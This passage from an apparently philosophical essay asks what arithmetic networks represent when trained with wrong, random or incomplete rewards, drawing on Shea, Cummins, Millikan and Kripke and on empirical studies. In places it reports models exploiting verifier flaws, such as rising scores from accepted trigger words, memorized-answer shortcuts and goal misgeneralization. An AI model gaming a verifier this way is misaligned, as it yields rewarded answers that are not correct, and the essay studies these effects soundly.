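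Training on random or incorrect rewards most likely changes which of its existing methods the model uses. If so, its number states would keep the content that earlier training gave them. Researchers could test this by fitting the number structure before the reward stage, then checking whether states patched from the old model into the new one still produce the right answers.

### Retrieving an answer instead of working it out

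In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of one of Shao and colleagues' models. They suspected the flawed rewards had taught it to recall memorized answers. On MATH-500, the right answers became more predictable to the model during training, while the text as a whole became less predictable. This happened neither in Llama nor on LiveMathBench, a test they treated as free of memorized problems.

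They traced the recall to layers 18 to 20, which seem to trigger it, and to later layers that adapt to the result. On MATH-500 problems that they classed as memorized, the trained model got 98% right and the original model 78%. To test the role of layers 18 to 20, they restored the original weights of one component there. The trained model's accuracy fell to 86%, losing more than half of the gain. The same change made no difference on LiveMathBench.

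But those layers were not enough by themselves. On another test, MinervaMath, a model with the new weights only in layers 18 to 22 scored 46%, below the original model's 50%.

Yan and colleagues also tried a more selective test on 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had learned to solve during training. A probe classed 79 of them as probably memorized, and on those the researchers halved the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19. The model then failed on 19 of the 128 problems. This is causal evidence for a shortcut, but the model still solved the other 109. Either it had improved in other ways too, or the intervention only weakened the shortcut.

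This is the closest real counterpart to the bypassing network. If the model retrieves an answer directly, any states it forms for the intermediate sums are irrelevant to its success on that problem, and they get content only from calculations that do use them. However, the bypass here leads to right answers, while the invented network uses its bypass to give the wrong answers in its key.

Yan and colleagues didn't examine number structure, so we can only infer that the model bypasses it when recalling answers. Scrambling the model's number states would test this. If the model still answered the memorized problems correctly but failed on new ones, we would know that the recalled answers don't depend on those states.

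### Verifiers with systematic errors

Random rewards are an extreme case. The verifiers that developers use are right most of the time, and their mistakes depend on their design. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers rule-based programs accept for maths problems are correct, but that these programs reject between 7% and 14% of right answers. A language model acting as verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) measures such errors by altering correct answers, in ways that either keep or change their meaning, and recording whether the verifier accepts the results. It finds systematic errors and notes that a model's reported accuracy depends on the settings of the program that checks its answers.

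When errors are random, a simple formula predicts their effect. Let *p* be the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and *q* the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

J = 1 − *p* − *q*.

Gupta and Joshi describe an analysis in which a model should learn to give right answers if J is positive, learn nothing if J is zero, and get worse if J is negative. The carry-dropping key rejects the true sum on 45% of problems. If it also accepted 5% of wrong answers, J would be 0.5, and we would expect the network to learn ordinary addition, but slowly.

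That prediction averages over problems with and without a carry. When there is no carry, the key is perfect and J is 1. When there is a carry, the key rejects every true sum and accepts the same wrong answer each time, so J is below zero. A network can detect from the digits whether there is a carry, so it can learn to treat the two kinds of problem differently.

In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the questions gave the model no such clue about which rewards were wrong. Lv and colleagues rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones on 40% of the training questions, close to the share with bad rewards under the carry-dropping key. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72% on MATH-500, only about 4 points below its score with accurate rewards.

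This model behaves like the plain adding network. It appears to have learned one correct method, even though that method loses some rewards. On Shea's theory, there is a good case that its number states represent true values, because giving true answers is the only general pattern that explains its successes. The result doesn't hold for every model, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of questions had reversed rewards. We would also want to know what the Qwen model answered on the reversed questions, and whether its number states matched those answers.

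Zhu et al., also covered in the survey, replaced the correct answers in the key with the model's own mistakes. When every answer in the key was supposedly wrong, the trained model scored an average of 9.8 points lower across five tests than when the key was accurate. This loss is surprisingly small, but 16.4% of the supposed mistakes were in fact correct.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) report the experiments closest to the running example. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added specific errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. When the verifier rejected right answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with accurate rewards.

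When the verifier accepted wrong answers close enough to the true one, accuracy rose and then stopped short of the normal level. By about the fiftieth step, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the models had little left to learn from. Here the feedback standard of success is an approximate answer. A state that represents the exact sum leads to no more reward than one that represents a nearby number, so Shea's evidential test gives no reason to prefer the exact content. If the models' states did represent exact sums, that content would have to come from pretraining. Researchers could test for it by checking whether the exact sum is still present when the answer is slightly off, and whether changing it changes the answer.

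In a third experiment, the verifier also accepted any response that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% with one word and fell to 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% for accurate rewards. The verifier accepted responses containing either word regardless of whether the arithmetic was correct, but the second word was associated with a method that produced more or less arbitrary numbers.

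The model that collapsed may have lost its number structure, or it may have kept the structure and stopped using it. Shea's theory would treat these outcomes differently if the model still used the structure for another task. Accuracy can't distinguish them, and neither can the rewards and written answers that Egashira and colleagues track. Someone would have to probe the collapsed model and then test whether restoring its original late layers brought the right answers back.

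They also found that one-sided errors can do more harm than balanced ones. A verifier that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the true answer could cause a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides caused only a plateau, even though it made more mistakes overall. The carry-dropping key's errors are also one-sided, because its wrong answers are always too low.

An answer key can also get worse during training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the model earned reward for agreeing with its own majority answer. It improved at first, then deteriorated quickly as more of the majority answers became wrong. When the researchers excluded the wrong majority answers from training, performance stayed stable.

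This reward stabilizes agreement among the model's own answers. If most of them become 32, then 32 counts as the successful answer, and no outside source corrects it. A hybrid theory's verdict would depend on whether the number states moved to 32 along with the answers, as in the column-adding network, or only the readout changed, as in the subtracting one. Measuring the same states repeatedly during training would show whether the states or the readout changed first.

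### Training that changes the representation

For the column-adding network, training has to change the number structure itself. None of the verifier studies shows this, but *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Goodfire, shows that training can change how a network represents something. The researchers trained models under added rules about which concepts they may express or rely on.

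They describe three ways such training can make a probe fail. The concept can shift to a different direction in the network's activation space, disappear from the layer, or remain in a more complicated form that a linear probe doesn't detect. In most of their experiments, a newly trained linear probe detected the concept again.

A probe that stops working is therefore weak evidence that a number structure has disappeared. Suppose we fit a helix to a network's number states, train the network on the carry-dropping key, and find that the old helix no longer fits. The whole helix may have rotated. If the later layers have adjusted to match, the relations among the number states are the same as before, and so is the content on Shea's theory. We would have evidence that the content had changed if those relations changed, for example if the state for 27 + 15 moved from near the state for 30 + 12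 to near the state for 20 + 12.

Fel and colleagues' training also differs from training with an ordinary verifier because it used the internal representation as part of the training signal. The original probe stayed largely reliable when training did not adjust the model directly through the probe's score. Training with an answer key doesn't act directly on the internal states either, so there is some reason to expect number structure to stay readable. However, their experiments concerned concepts such as flattery and harmfulness, not arithmetic.

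Researchers could look for a column-adding network by training a model on the carry-dropping key, refitting its number structure using only problems without a carry, and then checking which number its state matches at each layer when it is given 27 + 15. A subtracting network's state would match 42 in the middle layers and 32 only later, whereas a column-adding network's state would match 32 as soon as it had combined the two numbers. To rule out a bypassing network, the researchers would also have to move the 42-state and see whether the answer moved with it.

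## When correct training answers teach a different rule

A network can learn the wrong rule even if the verifier marks every training answer correctly. Suppose training uses only problems that add two two-digit numbers whose units digits sum to nine or less. These make up 4,455 of the 8,100 possible problems, and none of them needs a carry from units to tens. A network that adds the units and the tens separately and never carries gets all of them right. When later asked for 27 + 15, it answers 32, and the verifier marks the answer wrong.

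A network could easily learn this rule, because carries are much of what makes addition hard. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) points out that without carries, each digit of the answer depends on just two digits of the problem, so a model can work out all the digits in parallel. In one of its experiments, a model easily learned addition without carries from sums of up to five digits.

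We can call the number this network computes the carry-free sum. Suppose the network has the same internal structure, and perhaps even the same weights, as the column-adding network, which trained on the carry-dropping key. The column-adding network's verifier rewarded 32 as the answer to 27 + 15, but this network's verifier never received that problem during training.

### Whether 32 is a mistake

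The network enters the same state on 27 + 15 as on 20 + 12, a training problem whose right answer is 32. The state therefore stands for 32 on either view. The dispute is about whether the network represents the sum of 27 and 15 as 32, which is false, or their carry-free sum as 32, which is true.

If structure alone fixes content, the network makes no representational error. Its states match the structure of carry-free addition on all 8,100 problems, but match that of ordinary addition only on the 4,455 without a carry. Carry-free addition is therefore the better match, and the network's answers are correct carry-free sums. On this theory, the network could misrepresent only if something such as noise moved a state out of place, never by following the rule it learned.

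Every answer that earned a reward in training was both the true sum and the carry-free sum. If reward fixes content, one could argue that the network's answer of 32 is an error, because the verifier rewards only true sums and 32 isn't one. But anyone who argues this has to explain why the verifier rewarded the network for giving true sums and didn't equally reward it for giving carry-free sums.

### Properties that always occur together

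This is the problem Fodor raised about the frog, with true sums and carry-free sums in place of flies and little black things. Shea's reply relies on the fact that a causal explanation can stop being true when we replace one property with another, even if both apply to exactly the same things. He refers to Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*. If a sieve lets small balls through, and all the small balls happen to be green, there is selection of green balls but selection for small ones, because a small ball would still fall through if we painted it red.

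Another of Shea's examples shows how this affects content. A rainforest frog spawns in small pools of water, which in its habitat are nearly all inside pitcher plants. It finds the pools by the sight and smell of the plants. But spawning succeeds in any suitable pool, including one outside a plant. Shea concludes that the frog represents the location of water, although it detects the plant.

The network seems to be in the same position, with the carry-free sum in place of the plant and the true sum in place of the water. To find out which sum the verifier rewarded, we need a case where the two differ, such as 27 + 15. The verifier would accept the true sum, 42, and reject the carry-free sum, 32. So it rewarded carry-free sums only because they were also true sums.

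On this reasoning, Shea's theory implies that the network misrepresents the sum of 27 and 15, even though it is working just as training left it. Shea allows for misrepresentation without an internal fault when the circumstances differ from those in which the behaviour was stabilized. He also doesn't require a system to be able to tell what it represents from what it mistakes for it.

### When both properties are arithmetical

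Shea's reply is less secure for sums than for flies, because nobody can change what two numbers add up to. We can separate the true sum from the carry-free sum only by switching to another problem, so the test is about what the verifier would have done with problems it never received.

Suppose the verifier is a program that adds column by column and carries when necessary, which it never needs to do during this training. The network would have received the same rewards if an engineer had deleted the instruction to carry, so that instruction explains none of them. Yet only that instruction makes the program compute sums instead of carry-free sums. Shea could answer that the frog's case is similar, because a pellet would not have fed the frog's ancestors even if none of them ever met one. But each fly fed a frog because of its nutrients, and we can imagine the same fly without them, whereas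 we can't imagine 12 + 15 without its sum.

If the verifier instead looks up answers in a list of 4,455 entries, there may be no fact about how it would have treated 27 + 15. An ordinary calculator and a program that never carries would have produced the same list, so if we appeal to the list's origin, the network's content depends on which one was used. A theory based on causal history can accept this, but it is odd, because the network and its rewards would be the same either way.

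Shea also says that natural properties are better candidates for content than arbitrary disjunctions, but that doesn't exclude the carry-free sum. The carry-free sum looks arbitrary if we define it as the ordinary sum when the units digits add up to nine or less, and ten less than the ordinary sum otherwise. But if we start from columns of digits, it is the simpler operation, and ordinary addition needs an extra rule for carrying.

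Networks can also extend unfamiliar carry rules to new cases. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) trained small networks to add three-digit numbers under various carry rules and tested them on numbers of up to ten digits. How well they generalized depended on how symmetrical the rule was.

If the verifier is just a list, Shea would probably have to accept that nothing determines whether the network represents sums or carry-free sums. As with the plain adding network, this matters because the two readings often give different answers, in this case to 3,645 problems.

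### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke found a more general problem of this kind in Wittgenstein's work and published it in 1982. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, apply it to language models. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. But all of the person's past answers also fit a function that Kripke calls "quus":

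*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If the person had meant quus by "plus" all along, the right answer to "68 + 57" would be 5. Kripke's sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 = 125 but asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus. Their past answers can't be that fact, because they also fit quus and infinitely many other functions. For our network, the carry-free sum corresponds to quus, except that the network does go on to follow it.

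One answer is that people mean whatever function they are disposed to follow. Barman and colleagues object that this only moves the problem, because we then have to justify attributing a disposition to add rather than to quadd. For two-digit sums this worry is small, since we can run the network on all 8,100 problems. Kripke raised an objection that is harder to avoid. People are disposed to make mistakes, so what they would answer can't settle what they should answer. Likewise, the network's disposition to answer 32 doesn't make 32 correct.

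We can learn more from a network's internal structure than from a list of its dispositions to answer. The subtracting and column-adding networks give the same answer to every problem, but their structures differ, and they would respond differently if we changed their states. Structure can also reveal a slip. When the language model GPT-J answers ten too low, it probably forms the right state and then misreads it, which we couldn't tell from its answers alone. On Shea's theory, a new state can also get its number from its place in the structure before any reward depends on that state.

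But structure doesn't supply the standard of correctness that Kripke was looking for. In the network trained without carries, the structure places the state for 27 + 15 at 32. If structure determined which answer was correct, 32 would be correct, and so would the answer of any other network that followed its own structure. The structure is also finite, so states arranged to fit sums up to 198 fit every function that differs from addition only for sums above 198.

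In a hybrid theory, structure can explain how the network answers new problems, while the history of rewards determines whether those answers are correct. But Kripke's problem of which rule is being followed then arises for the verifier. Suppose the verifier's program stores numbers in 32 bits, so that adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 gives a negative number. If what training rewarded depends on what the verifier would have accepted, then training rewarded addition with this flaw, not ordinary addition. Excluding the flaw because it never affected a reward would also exclude the instruction to carry, which never affected a reward in the no-carry training.

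Shea can tolerate this for two-digit sums, because the flaw makes no difference there and he expects simple systems to have somewhat indeterminate contents. If the verifier is an adding program, his theory gives a reason to count 42 as correct and 32 as a mistake, but not to say that the network represents addition over all numbers.

Kripke's own answer was that a new use of a word is correct if it survives a community's practice of correcting its members. Barman and colleagues point out that speakers remain subject to this correction, whereas a model being tested is only checked against a fixed record of past judgements. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) also appeals to the norms and conventions of a language. On such views, 32 is wrong because of what people mean by "+", however the network was trained. This explains well why the written answer is wrong, but it helps less with the network's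 internal states, because Shea wants their content to be independent of how anyone interprets them.

### Competent behaviour with the wrong aim

A network that fails on new problems may be following a different rule, or it may have broken down. Shah and colleagues drew this distinction with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, the agent broke down and got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner and kept losing reward. Shah and colleagues count only the second failure as goal misgeneralization.

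In one of their examples, they gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked arithmetic problems. In each, a computer requested the values of two unknowns from the user before evaluating an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded, "What's 6?" After the user replied that 6 was 6, it gave the right answer, 8.

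All ten examples fitted both the rule of asking for each unknown and the rule of asking at least one question. Gopher could still add, so its error was not a general loss of ability. But Shah and colleagues define a goal by behaviour and don't require a model to represent it, so the result doesn't show whether any state in Gopher represented 6 as an unknown.

They also repeated the experiment in which an agent runs to the end of a game level and ignores the coin. The agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, which confirms that it wasn't responding to the coin. When they varied the coin's position during training, but only within the last fifth of each level, the agent learned to find it anywhere. A modest number of problems with carries might similarly teach our network to carry, though this is only an analogy.

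### Adding only the last few digits

The clearest real counterpart to carry-free addition comes from models trained only on short numbers. *It Ain't That Bad* (2023) reported that models trained on three-digit sums treated longer numbers as if only their last three digits existed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied this pattern in more detail in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*. They trained small transformers on correct sums in which the longer number had four digits. The models scored 0% on sums with five to nine digits.

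But these wrong answers followed a rule. If we write *a* mod 10,000 for the last four digits of *a*, the models computed

(*a* mod 10,000) + (*b* mod 10,000).

For 91,234 + 15,678, the rule adds only the last four digits of each number, 1,234 + 5,678, and gives 6,912 instead of 106,912. When Xu and colleagues scored the models' answers against this rule, accuracy was 100% at every length from one digit to nine. The rule agrees with addition on every training problem, so the models had learned a function other than addition from correct answers, rather than breaking down.

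Which function the models learned depended partly on how they tracked position. Xu and colleagues' models learned a separate marker for each position in the text, and the markers for a fifth digit never appeared with anything useful in training. In work they cite, models that encoded relative positions could add twenty-digit numbers after training on five-digit sums. Training on similar correct answers can therefore produce different structures, as *Convergent Evolution* found with different optimizers. A theory based on structure alone would imply that these models have different contents, whereas one based on reward would imply that the same standard applies to them.

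Sometimes a shortcut makes no difference to the answers. Xu and colleagues trained other models to give only the remainder after dividing a sum by 100. These models also ignored all but the last four digits, yet they scored 100% on numbers of up to nine digits, because the higher digits don't affect this remainder. The higher digits do affect the remainder after division by 101, and on that task accuracy fell to about 1% or less on longer numbers, while the answers still matched the shortened rule 100% of the time. For division by 100, the shortened rule and the intended one are the same function, so there is no rival operation for the models to represent.

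It is less clear where the mistake occurs in 91,234 + 15,678. A model might represent the two numbers correctly and then combine them wrongly. Or it might miss the first digit of each, represent them as 1,234 and 5,678, and add those correctly. In that case its internal states would misrepresent the problem. Xu and colleagues tested outputs and did not trace the internal computation, so their results don't settle this.

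### A hundreds digit that works as a carry flag

Shintani (2026) examined a similar failure more closely in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*. He trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in a fixed form such as 49+07=056. The hundreds digit of each answer is 0 or 1, and it is 1 exactly when the tens column produces a carry. The training answers therefore fit two readings of that digit, either as the number of hundreds or as a flag for whether there was a carry.

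The readings give different answers for three-digit numbers. In 241 + 320, the true hundreds digit is 5, but a flag would be 0 because no carry arrives from the tens. Before testing this, Shintani found that one model got 92% of sums right in the training format but less than 0.1% when he wrote the same sums with an extra leading zero, as in 049+007, so he trained models on both formats. These models still got almost no true three-digit sums right, and at the hundreds position they strongly favored the flag over the true digit.

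In one set of tests, a model scored the flag an average of 288 higher than the true digit. After more training on the familiar kind of sums, the gap was 336. After the same amount of extra training with examples aimed at the hundreds digit, the true digit scored 110 higher than the flag. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the share of answers with both top digits right rose from 0.02% to 69%. But the model usually got the lower digits wrong, so only about 3% of the full answers were correct.

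This case is harder for Shea's reply than the frog case is, because the two properties do more than occur together. When both numbers are below 100, the carry from the tens puts a 1 in the hundreds place, so a state that tracks the carry contributes to the right answer through a step in the computation itself. One could reasonably say that this state represents the carry correctly, even on 241 + 320, and that the mistake comes when the readout writes the carry flag where the hundreds digit should go.

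That verdict assumes the model has a separate internal state for the carry. Shintani's evidence comes from answers, scores and the digits the model attends to, and he says it isn't a proof from the model's weights. If the only relevant state is the one that produces the hundreds digit, the choice between the two readings remains open.

A model that adds correctly may not follow the method taught in school. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained transformers to add four numbers and found that the models learned the highest digit of the answer first and the units last. When they replaced the highest digit in the training answers with a random one, the models failed to learn the lower digits. Zhao and colleagues think that training first fits the strongest correlations in the data, and that learning these makes other patterns learnable. They measured outputs,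 though, and didn't identify the models' internal representations.

### Better structure without the general rule

Barman and colleagues tested whether better number representations help models handle longer sums. They trained three versions of the language model Qwen3-0.6B on numbers of up to 20 digits. The first received plain text, the second received added numerical features, and the third received markers showing which digits belonged to the same column.

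| Version | Up to 20 digits | 21 or 22 digits | 23 or 24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Numerical features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Column markers | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

They also trained another model, Llama-3.2-1B, on numbers of up to 15 digits, with and without numerical features. A linear probe recovered the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time from the plain version, barely above chance, but 84.8% of the time from the version with numerical features. Yet the version with numerical features got only 26.7% of sums right when the numbers were one or two digits longer, and 0.1% when they were three or four digits longer.

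So a network can represent part of the number structure correctly but still fail to extend the whole operation to longer numbers. The probe doesn't show that the model used the information, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both representing long numerals and adding them. They also don't report a rule that fits the wrong answers, so their model, unlike those of Xu and colleagues, may have failed without learning a different rule.

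They claim too much when they describe the collapse as what the plus and quus problem predicts, because Kripke's argument makes no prediction about accuracy. It would apply just as well to a model that got every sum right at every length tested, since quus-like functions could still differ from addition on longer numbers.

Correct answers also don't always show which procedure a model follows. In another test, Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit rule for adding digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the steps correctly in only 24 of those 90.

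Networks sometimes learn the intended rule even for cases missing from their training. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to predict a row of binary cells, each of which changes according to its neighbours. The researchers withheld one entry of the rule, and the model recovered it with up to 100% accuracy. From its weights they extracted an exact circuit for XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. This circuit explains why the model extended the rule as it did. But the model lacked only direct training on the missing entry, and the researchers traced its success to the training signal, so the training may have favoured the right entry indirectly. The no-carry problems do not favour addition in this way.

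Researchers who study addition can run into the same difficulty as the network. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) observes that most work on addition circuits has left out problems with carries. A circuit that explains a model's answers only on problems without carries is consistent with both ordinary addition and adding each column separately. The paper also says that nobody has found a representation that researchers can change to update both an output digit and the resulting carry correctly while leaving the rest of the calculation intact. For our network, a similar test would start with 21 + 15 and change the internal state for the units digit 1 to the state for 7. If the answer changed from 36 to 42, the network would be carrying, and if it changed to 32, it would be adding the columns separately.

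## How other theories that combine structure and use judge the same cases

On Shea's theory, the network trained without carries misrepresents the sum of 27 and 15, at least if its verifier was an adding program. Other philosophers also appeal to structure and use but combine them differently, and on one of these theories the network misrepresents nothing.

### Content from structure, target from use

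In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins (1996) distinguishes a representation's content, which is what it stands for, from its target, which is what the system needs it to stand for. Structure fixes the content, because a representation represents everything that shares its structure. The function of the process that produces the representation fixes the target. An error is a mismatch between content and target.

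His main example is a chess program in an endgame. To choose a move, the program has to represent the position that a certain series of moves would produce. It fills in a table of squares and pieces, but the table shows a different position, a stalemate, so the program rejects the move. The target is the position the moves would really produce, because that is what the computation requires at that point, and the content is the position in the table. If either determined the other, they could never differ, and the program could never be wrong.

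Cummins's example of a driverless car steered by a slot in a card shows how little this notion of content depends on use. On his theory, the card represents the shape of the track even while it lies in a drawer. If someone puts the card in a car on another track, its content stays the same, but the target changes and the car crashes.

Cummins's theory has to be extended somewhat to cover number states, because he usually has in mind the structure inside a single representation, like the streets on a map. In a network, it is the arrangement of all the number states that matches arithmetic. But Cummins also discusses whole schemes of representation, so we can treat the number states as one scheme.

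In the subtracting network, the 42-state then has the content 42. The readout needs the true sum at that point, so the target is also 42 and there is no error. In the column-adding network, content and target are both 32. The bypassing network's state has the content 42, like the subtracting network's, because its states are arranged just as well. But nothing later in the network needs that state, so it has no target and can't be right or wrong.

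In the plain adding network, the content is 42, but the target is uncertain. If the network's task is to give the listed answer, the target is 32 and the state is incorrect. If its task is to give the true sum, the state is correct. Cummins's theory settles what the state represents, but the uncertainty in Shea's theory reappears as uncertainty about the target. The target is also uncertain in the network trained without carries. Its state for 27 + 15 has the content 32, which is an error only if training gave the network the function of representing true sums.

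*More about Error*, a chapter of the same book, distinguishes forced from unforced errors. An error is forced if the scheme has no representation of the target. For example, the Fahrenheit scale can't represent ratios of temperatures. An error is unforced if the scheme has the right representation but the system uses another. If the targets are true sums, the network trained without carries makes both kinds of error. It has a state for 42, which it forms on 30 + 12, so its error on 27 + 15 is unforced. But it has no state for any sum from 190 to 198, because those sums always need a carry from the units. Of its 3,645 errors, the 45 on problems with those sums are forced. Cummins suggests that forced errors may be harder to correct, because they require a new scheme and therefore a change to the system's architecture.

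Cummins also warns against defining accuracy as whatever works. A field mouse may do better with a fast detector that often mistakes crows for hawks than with a slow, accurate one. Each false alarm still wastes the mouse's time and energy, so the detector is effective in spite of its errors. The faulty key case is stranger because, if the designers' purpose sets the target, the column-adding network is rewarded for its errors. Cummins can still call them errors because he doesn't use reward to measure accuracy.

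### Too many readings of one structure

Ruth Millikan thinks Cummins can't leave the user out of his theory. In *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, Millikan (2021) points out that a physical map matches a city only after someone has chosen which marks and relations to compare. With a suitable choice, the chess program's table could represent any position. Cummins accepts that a representation represents everything that shares its structure, and expects the target to keep this from making content indiscriminate.

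The addition networks show why this is risky. Relabelling every number state ten lower preserves the states' order and spacing, so if every such reading counts, the 42-state represents 32 as well as 42. In the plain adding network, every state would then match its target, whichever number the target is.

Cummins could reply that the only scheme that counts is the one the system is designed to use. Millikan thinks he has to say this for his claims to have any substance. But then use helps to fix what a representation stands for, which he set out to deny. She also finds it odd that, on his theory, a representation can be correct even if it is upside down relative to its user and the user breaks down as a result. The objection seems decisive against the claim that structure alone fixes content, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between content and target.

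### Content that nobody has used yet

In 2006 Cummins and colleagues argued in *Representation and unexploited content* that a representation can have content its system can't yet exploit. They think that any theory suited to cognitive science must allow for this, and that teleosemantics can't, because content that has never guided behaviour has never contributed to success.

Cummins's book gives the example of Galileo, who let the area under a line represent the distance a moving body covers. For steady acceleration the area is a triangle, which he could measure. For uneven acceleration the line curves, and the geometry of the time had no way to compare the resulting area with others. The area still represented the distance, although nobody could use it.

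The bypassing network is a similar case. If we trained it to pick the larger of two sums, it would probably learn quickly, because its unused states are already in the right order. Cummins can say that the network learns to use content its states already had, while Shea can say that the correspondence already existed and acquires content when the network starts to use it. Both accounts explain the fast learning equally well, so no experiment on the network would decide between them.

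Galileo's diagram supports Cummins more strongly than the network does because Galileo had decided that area would stand for distance, including in the curved figures. This reason doesn't apply to the network, because nobody decided what its states would stand for.

### Success that depends on similarity

Some theories concern what makes an internal state a representation. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, imagines three people crossing an unfamiliar city. One follows a local, one follows a trail of red balls, and one uses a map. All three are guided, but only the map user's success depends on a structural match between the map and the streets. Gładziejewski concludes that a representation must guide action and that its success in doing so must depend non-accidentally on structural similarity. He presents this as an account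 of what it takes to work as a representation, which leaves open what determines the representation's content.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, give "depend" a causal meaning. They follow the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that one variable causes another if intervening on the first alone would change the second. Their variables are the degree of similarity and the degree of success. If we distorted a rat's internal map of a maze, the rat's success at finding food should fall in proportion to the distortion.

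The bypassing network fails this test because scrambling its number states changes none of its answers. The subtracting network passes if the relevant similarity is to the true sums, and the column-adding network passes if it is to the sums without carries.

The plain adding network gives a mixed result. If we scramble all its states, it loses the rewards it now gets on problems without a carry, so similarity to the true sums matters there. But moving its states to match the key would raise its reward, as in Shea's evidential test, while making them less similar to the true sums. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski allow for similarity that helps only up to a point. More similarity stops helping here because the key is wrong, whereas in their examples it stops helping because a very detailed map takes too many resources to use or fits accidental details of past data.

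Their notion of success doesn't resolve the matter, because they take a component's function to be what it contributes to some capacity of the larger mechanism. The verdict therefore depends on whether we want to explain how the plain adding network adds or how well it matches the key. Shea at least has a historical reason for preferring one standard.

For the network trained without carries, moving its states to the true sums would raise its score on all two-digit problems from 55% to 100%. So if success means giving true sums on all those problems, its structure is an imperfect model of addition. The same change would have made no difference during training, which included no problems with carries.

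One might object that the map causes the rat's success and similarity has no causal role of its own, since we can change the similarity only by changing the map or the maze. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer that the map determines how the rat behaves, but whether that behaviour succeeds also depends on the maze. If both change together, the rat can take a different route and still find the food. So no particular map helps or hinders success in every maze, but a closer match between map and maze reliably helps, within limits.

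This reply works well for the listed answers, because we can replace the key as easily as the maze. It works less well for true sums. Since 27 + 15 can't have a different sum, each arrangement of the network's states has a fixed degree of similarity to ordinary addition, and we could credit the network's success to the arrangement just as well as to the similarity. To separate the two, we would have to change the task, for example by asking for sums modulo 100 and checking whether the same arrangement now led to wrong answers on sums of 100 or more.

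Morgan (2013) raises a more basic problem in *Representations gone mental*. He argues that structural representations occur even in plants and are no different from receptors, which are states that merely respond to something. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat bends by different amounts at different temperatures. Its possible shapes therefore match the possible temperatures, which seems to make the strip a structural representation.

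Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the thermostat doesn't need the match. If the strip's shape at 33°C were closer to its shape at 17°C than to its shape at 34°C, the thermostat would still work as long as the 33°C shape set the furnace correctly. A map rearranged in this way would stop working. We could apply the same test to an addition network. If the network stores a separate response for every pair of number states, we can rearrange the states and relink the responses, and it will add as well as before. But if it adds angles, rearranging the states will break it, because the angles for 27 and 15 must add up to the angle for 42.

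They also require a source of control inside the system. A driver who follows satellite navigation acts on what the device computes, whereas someone who turns left at the church merely reacts to the church. An addition network meets this condition only weakly, because it computes a sum that isn't written in the problem but does so only when given a problem.

### Checking one correspondence against another

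A network's number states can correspond to several things at once, and Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, make this central to their theory. They start from the idea of a classification, which sorts particular items, or tokens, under types. Two classifications *A* and *B* match exactly if we can pair each type in *A* with a type in *B*, and each token in *B* with a token in *A*, so that for every type *a* and token *b*:

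the token paired with *b* has type *a* if and only if *b* has the type paired with *a*.

Let *A* sort the plain adding network's states by the number they line up with, and let *B* sort problems by their true sums. We pair each problem with the state it produces. The condition requires, for example, that a problem's state line up with 42 if and only if the problem adds up to 42. This holds for every number on all 8,100 two-digit problems, so the match is exact.

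When *B* sorts the problems by their listed answers, the condition fails for 27 + 15 at 42, because the state lines up with 42 but the key doesn't list it. It also fails at 32, which the key lists but the state doesn't line up with. It holds trivially for every other number, such as 57, because the state doesn't line up with that number and the key doesn't list it. Mamak and Miłkowski also recognize a partial match, which needs the condition to hold only for some tokens and types. That is a very low standard, so how close the match is matters much more than whether there is one. The plain adding network has a partial match with the key and an exact one with addition.

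Their account of how a system exploits such matches matters more. They think a representational mechanism must refer to a target, identify its characteristics and evaluate information about it, for instance by checking whether different sources agree. A typewriter doesn't qualify because it responds to information from the typist but can't evaluate it.

None of the addition networks, as described so far, does any checking. The bypassing network comes closest, because it has a state for the true sum and a separate route that gives 32. If it compared the two and withheld its answer when they differed, it would be evaluating information about the sum. Because the networks lack such a check, Mamak and Miłkowski would probably say that they compute without representing.

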